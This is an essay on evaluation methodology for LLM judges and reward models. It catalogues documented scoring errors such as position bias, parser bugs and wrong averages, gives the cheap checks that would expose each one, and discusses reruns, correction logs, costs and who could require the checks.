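For most of the documented errors, reporting one extra number would have revealed the mistake, and the harness usually already had that number or could calculate it in seconds. This table lists the easiest check that would have exposed each error.

| Documented error | Cheapest check | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always first, old JudgeSense | Score of a rule that always answers A | 100% |
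| Position bias, RewardAnything on JudgeBench | Separate score for each answer order | 77.1% and 65.1% |
| Unreadable verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro pilot | Share of readable verdicts and the points given to the rest | About 76% readable |
| Stray "true" taken as a verdict, maths model | Share of outputs with an answer in the requested form | Less than half |
| Macro-average on JudgeBench, Skywork | Correct answers per category, category sizes and the formula | 286 of 350, or 81.7% |
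| Four-section average among five-section ones, Prometheus | Number of sections in each average | 4 instead of 5 |
| Score depends on batch size, Beaver | Second run at another batch size, same template | 42.9% and 47.6% |
| Rank changes between identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini | Repeated runs with an interval | 7th and 11th place |
| Single-run and 32-rating scores in one row, DeepSeek-GRM | Source and number of ratings for each copied score | 86.0% and 88.5% |
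| Unverified score near the top, Salesforce | Release status and who ran the test | Developer's own run |
| Unexplained maths score, Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 | Per-item outputs | Whether verdicts were missing or wrong |

Some of these checks work only if somebody looks at the result. Skywork's paper printed category scores that were enough to show its 83.4% average was wrong, yet a later version still had that average. Reporting the batch size also isn't enough to catch the padding fault, because others who use the same size can reproduce the fault along with the score. Running the test at a second batch size reveals it, as in the case Interconnects described.

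Counting how often each verdict occurs takes even less work. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge graded a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run gave 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect", so a model with 1.5 billion parameters seemed to have initially answered every question correctly. A parser bug caused this, evidently by matching the "correct" in "incorrect". The researchers had saved the model's answers, so the repair took a few minutes and about 1,000 new judge calls per model.

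### Reporting what the parser couldn't read

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in seven judges, lists each judge's token limit, the share of outputs that reached it, the share with no valid score, and the causes of the failures. Every judge failed on less than 3% of outputs, so leaving out the failures could not have changed the results much.

When unreadable outputs are common, a range is more informative than a single score. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often judges change their verdicts after a rewrite. Gemini Flash changed 7.6% of its verdicts if the unreadable pairs are left out and 26.6% if they all count as changes. The true rate must lie between those figures. A leaderboard could report accuracy as a range in the same way without extra work, and readers could see which rankings depend on the unreadable outputs.

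Bellibatlu and colleagues also count refusals separately from malformed outputs. On their relevance task, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and returned malformed output another 22.4% of the time. A better parser or a higher token limit might recover some of the malformed outputs but wouldn't help with the refusals.

### Baselines, intervals and a fixed plan

*CLM-as-a-Judge* illustrates most of these rules. It tests CLM-v0.1-8B, a model that chooses among answers by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The main results table also includes three baselines that don't depend on what the answers mean: always picking the first option, picking at random, and picking the longer answer.

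On HaluEval, where a judge must spot made-up facts, the baselines revealed a misleading score that a comparison with chance alone would have missed. CLM scored 58.1%, significantly better than 50% in the planned statistical test. But it had given every item the same label, so it scored the same as always picking the first option would.

The same baseline, which always picks the first answer, scores 50% on JudgeBench in the paper but would score zero under JudgeBench's both-orders rule. This scoring doesn't match the paper's description of its accuracies as following each benchmark's official rule, so a reader could easily compare Qwen3-8B's 61.1% with stricter scores from elsewhere.

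The hosted judge, Qwen3-32B, scores 72.6% on RM-Bench in one table and 76.0% in another. The difference would look like an error without the caption identifying one score as the mean of the four subject scores and the other as the mean over all items.

The study computes confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts 10,000 times, which keeps related items together. CLM's interval on JudgeBench runs from 42.6% to 51.8%, which includes chance. The author also fixed the hypotheses, data splits and tests before scoring any test item, and published a hash of the plan so that later edits could be detected. The paper discloses two departures from the plan. One was moving Qwen3-32B to a cloud service, which ruled out a planned cost comparison.

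A fixed plan stops researchers from choosing whichever average or failure rule favors their model after they see the results. It doesn't prevent bugs, and per-item outputs are more useful for catching those. When the harness can't parse a reply from Qwen3-8B, it records the first valid label and flags the item. If that label is A in both orders, the result looks like position bias. The flags should let outsiders distinguish parsing failures from actual position bias.

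The paper also reports how much text each model received. Laya, a small baseline model, could read only 512 tokens, so the harness shortened 99% of its JudgeBench items and kept 42% of the text. Its score of 49.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge complete answers.

### What JudgeArena records

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, present software that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard with whichever judge the user chooses. Each run saves its verdicts and a metadata file, which contains:

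- the exact command and all main settings, including defaults the user didn't type;
- the versions of the code, Python and the main libraries;
- counts of wins, losses, ties and missing verdicts;
- token counts and the number of texts cut short, where available;
- hashes of the judge's prompts and of the list of test items.

If two people get different scores, they can compare the files to find a changed prompt or library. The file can also show details that the score doesn't, such as how missing verdicts were handled. A printed example has 30 comparisons with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts, and a win rate of 14.3%. With each tie counted as half a win, that is 4 out of 28, so the code evidently dropped the missing verdicts. Counting them as losses would have given 13.3%.

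Scores from JudgeArena still differ from those on the original leaderboards. The software keeps each benchmark's prompts but uses its own method of judging. Arena-Hard's original judge writes its own answer first and then picks one of five verdicts. AlpacaEval's reads the preference from the probability of a single token and adjusts for length, and MT-Bench's usually rates one answer at a time. JudgeArena's default is to show the judge both answers, ask for a score from 0 to 10 for each, and convert the difference into a probability:

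P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A))).

Scores of 10 and 9 give the better answer a 57% probability, and scores of 10 and 1 give it 94%. The judge model is usually different too, and JudgeArena compares MT-Bench answers with GPT-4's instead of those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the official default baseline. The metadata makes a JudgeArena score easier to repeat, but Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their scores aren't comparable with published leaderboards, including Arena-Hard's, or even between versions of their own software.

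In their case study of eight models, the judge saw each pair in only one order. The settings table discloses this, but readers can't use it to calculate position bias. The truncation counts are more useful. They show that EuroLLM-1.7B, which came last, hit its output limit on 24.1% of its answers, which win rates alone would not reveal.

The records also don't prevent errors in the paper's text. The text gives the second- and third-placed models average ranks of 2.222 and 3.056, but the table gives 2.111 and 3.167, which are correct given its scores. *CLM-as-a-Judge* prevents this kind of mismatch by using code to insert every number in its abstract and tables from a results file.

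### Reruns and second judges

Ayyagari proposes that evaluators rerun the judge at least five times for every leaderboard entry and report the score from each run, along with a flip rate and its confidence interval. They would also disable stored responses and report the reasoning budget. Two neighbouring models would count as tied unless resampling the prompts reliably separates them.

Five runs are enough to show that a judge is unstable, but too few to give a precise estimate for any single item. If a model loses an item five times out of five, the 95% interval for its chance of winning still extends above 40%. The number of runs also has to appear beside the results, because the count of items on which the judge changes its verdict rises with more runs, although the average flip rate does not.

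He also recommends at least two judges from different model families. He tested 15 expected orderings, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held with every judge that tested them. Five more reruns with Gemini would not have revealed those four disagreements, so the money may be better spent on a second judge.

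Ayyagari's study doesn't meet every rule in the table. The main experiment always showed the baseline model's answer first, and the verdicts from each run are available only on request while he prepares a public release. The study handles corrections better, with ten changes listed in the revised paper. One corrects the answer order, which the first version had backwards, and another corrects the error rate at which a run would stop from 5% to 1% or less.

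### Versions and corrections

Liu wants every score reported with the version of the scoring code and test data that produced it. When maintainers regrade old results, they should publish the scores before and after. τ²-bench did this for its banking tasks and later put results from its new major version on a separate tab. A before-and-after table would also have been useful when RewardBench dropped the older preference sets, since removing them changed some models' scores by more than three points.

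A published correction doesn't necessarily change the score people see. The agent leaderboard HAL still shows the old scores beside the new warnings, and anyone who had already downloaded the data or copied a score into a paper would miss the warnings. Liu therefore suggests that the dataset include a machine-readable correction file listing the affected records and the rule for fixing them.

A reward model leaderboard should show the corrected score in the main column and the old one in a note. A maintainer can make that change in minutes but has no control over a results table in somebody else's paper that other researchers have already copied.

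### Automated checks and their limits

Bellibatlu and colleagues automatically run eight checks on the files for each of JudgeSense's four tasks whenever the code changes. A release fails if the data contains duplicates, contradictory labels, labels that are nearly all the same, or too strong a shortcut based on length. A check also fails if it can't read its input, because a check that opened an empty file would otherwise find no errors and pass.

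A separate audit of the released prompts confirms that both wordings ask for the same set of labels and that neither reverses the question, as happened in the withdrawn benchmark. But code can't show that a judge treats "factually correct" and "accurate" as meaning the same thing. No independent person or model rated the 40 pairs of instructions for this release. A model-based check had found all the pairs equivalent, but Bellibatlu and colleagues disregarded it because its validators had consulted the code that generated the pairs.

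They also disclose that they preregistered the main measure before the full set of runs but added several thresholds about 70 minutes after saving the first judge's full results. They had already seen the relevant accuracies when they set two of these thresholds, so they report those tests as descriptive only.

### When the audit has the bug

*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) looks for errors in its own audit code. The audit tested five safety benchmarks on two open-weight models by altering the questions and measuring whether the answers changed. On two benchmarks, one alteration, meant to change the labels on the answer options, never reached the model because the scorer built its prompts in a separate file that still used the old labels.

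Their first check looked at the wrong file and found that only 0.2% and 1.8% of the prompts on the two benchmarks were unchanged. In the file the scorer actually used, all the prompts were unchanged on both benchmarks. The models would have looked perfectly stable because the change was never applied to the prompts they were scored on.

Other faults resemble those in judge benchmarks. A data loader put the correct options first, and one model scored 100%. A parser could read only 44% of another set of answers and marked the rest wrong.

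Li and colleagues also introduced a bug while fixing an earlier one. Their new scorer compared the probabilities of two words but had access to only the model's 50 most likely next words. On most items, neither word was in the top 50, so the scorer gave both the same value and defaulted to the more common label. The measured effect of rewording the question was exactly zero. They found the bug only when they inspected the probabilities for individual items.

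They recommend publishing a log of such errors. Each entry would include the wrong number, the corrected number, how the error was found, and a test that fails on the old code. They also list six conditions for trusting an audit, including that at least 95% of answers are readable. Two of the conditions were still only proposals, so none of their ten model and benchmark combinations could pass. This is a small case study and can't show how common these faults are. But Liu also had to correct his audit of HAL, after his first method missed 73 conversations that the grader had scored.

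Maintainers could easily test the checks on data with a known fault. They could put every correct answer first in a copy of the benchmark, or delete a tenth of the verdicts, and confirm that the checks detect the fault.

### Private tests

Besides its labels for how open each model is, Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* suggests private test sets as a longer-term remedy for contamination, and gives Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard as an example. Developers can't train on test items that nobody has published.

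Outsiders can't recompute the scores on a private benchmark, so a parser bug could remain for years unless the maintainers found it themselves. Wang could run his five-letter test only because JudgeBench's questions and answers are public.

A private benchmark could still publish its scoring code, category sizes, verdict counts and the score a judge would get by always answering A. It could also release a sample of items with every model's outputs, and publish old questions when it retires them. The outputs need to include raw scores as well as right-or-wrong marks. RewardBench 2, for example, calculates part of its ties score from the margins between answers' scores, so nobody can reproduce it from the marks alone.

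### What the checks would cost

For scalar reward models, the checks take very little time. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports about a quarter of a second per RewardBench item for an 8B reward model on one Apple M5 Max computer. At that speed, a second run over all 2,985 pairs would take about 12 minutes.

Hosted judges cost more. Ayyagari spent about $5,000 on roughly half a million judge calls, or $10 per thousand. At that price, the cost per judge would be:

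| Benchmark | One run, one order | One run, both orders | Five runs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs | $4 | $7 | $35 |
| RewardBench, 2,985 pairs | $30 | $60 | $300 |
| RM-Bench, 11,943 comparisons | $120 | $240 | $1,200 |

Five runs in both orders on all three benchmarks would cost about $1,500 per judge, or $12,000 for a leaderboard with eight judges. Prices vary widely. Lushtaku and colleagues list prices of $0.25 to $4.16 per thousand verdicts for judges that write only scores, but a judge that reasons at length could cost far more than $10 per thousand.

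Leaderboard maintainers should prioritize judging each pair of responses in both orders over running five repeats. This only doubles the number of model calls, and position bias has changed scores by more than most reruns have. Maintainers could then estimate the flip rate by repeating a few hundred randomly chosen items. The other rules, such as reporting verdict counts and the averaging formula, need a few lines of code and no new model calls.

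A leaderboard can't solve the problem of unreleased models and data by spending money, because developers may have commercial reasons to keep them private.

### Who would have to require them

Leaderboard maintainers are best placed to require most of these checks. They control the harness, so one change can add verdict counts and separate scores for each order to every new entry. They can also refuse to rank submitted scores that lack this information. The Rollout Cards survey found that voluntary reporting of failed runs hasn't worked well so far.

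Conferences and journals would have to set the rules for tables in papers, where the Skywork averaging error and many copied baselines appeared. They already use reproducibility checklists, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* came with one. They could easily add one item for the averaging rule and another for the source of each baseline, but a checklist helps only if reviewers read the answers. Reviewers do sometimes catch errors, as one did with the fixed order in JudgeSense.

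Only the companies that host models can keep old versions available or let users switch off stored responses. Large customers could ask for both in their contracts. Regulators have more power but know less about the details. Li and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires documented evaluation evidence but doesn't prescribe a particular academic benchmark. A regulator could ask for the share of readable verdicts as part of that evidence, but would probably rely on a standard that benchmark maintainers had already written.
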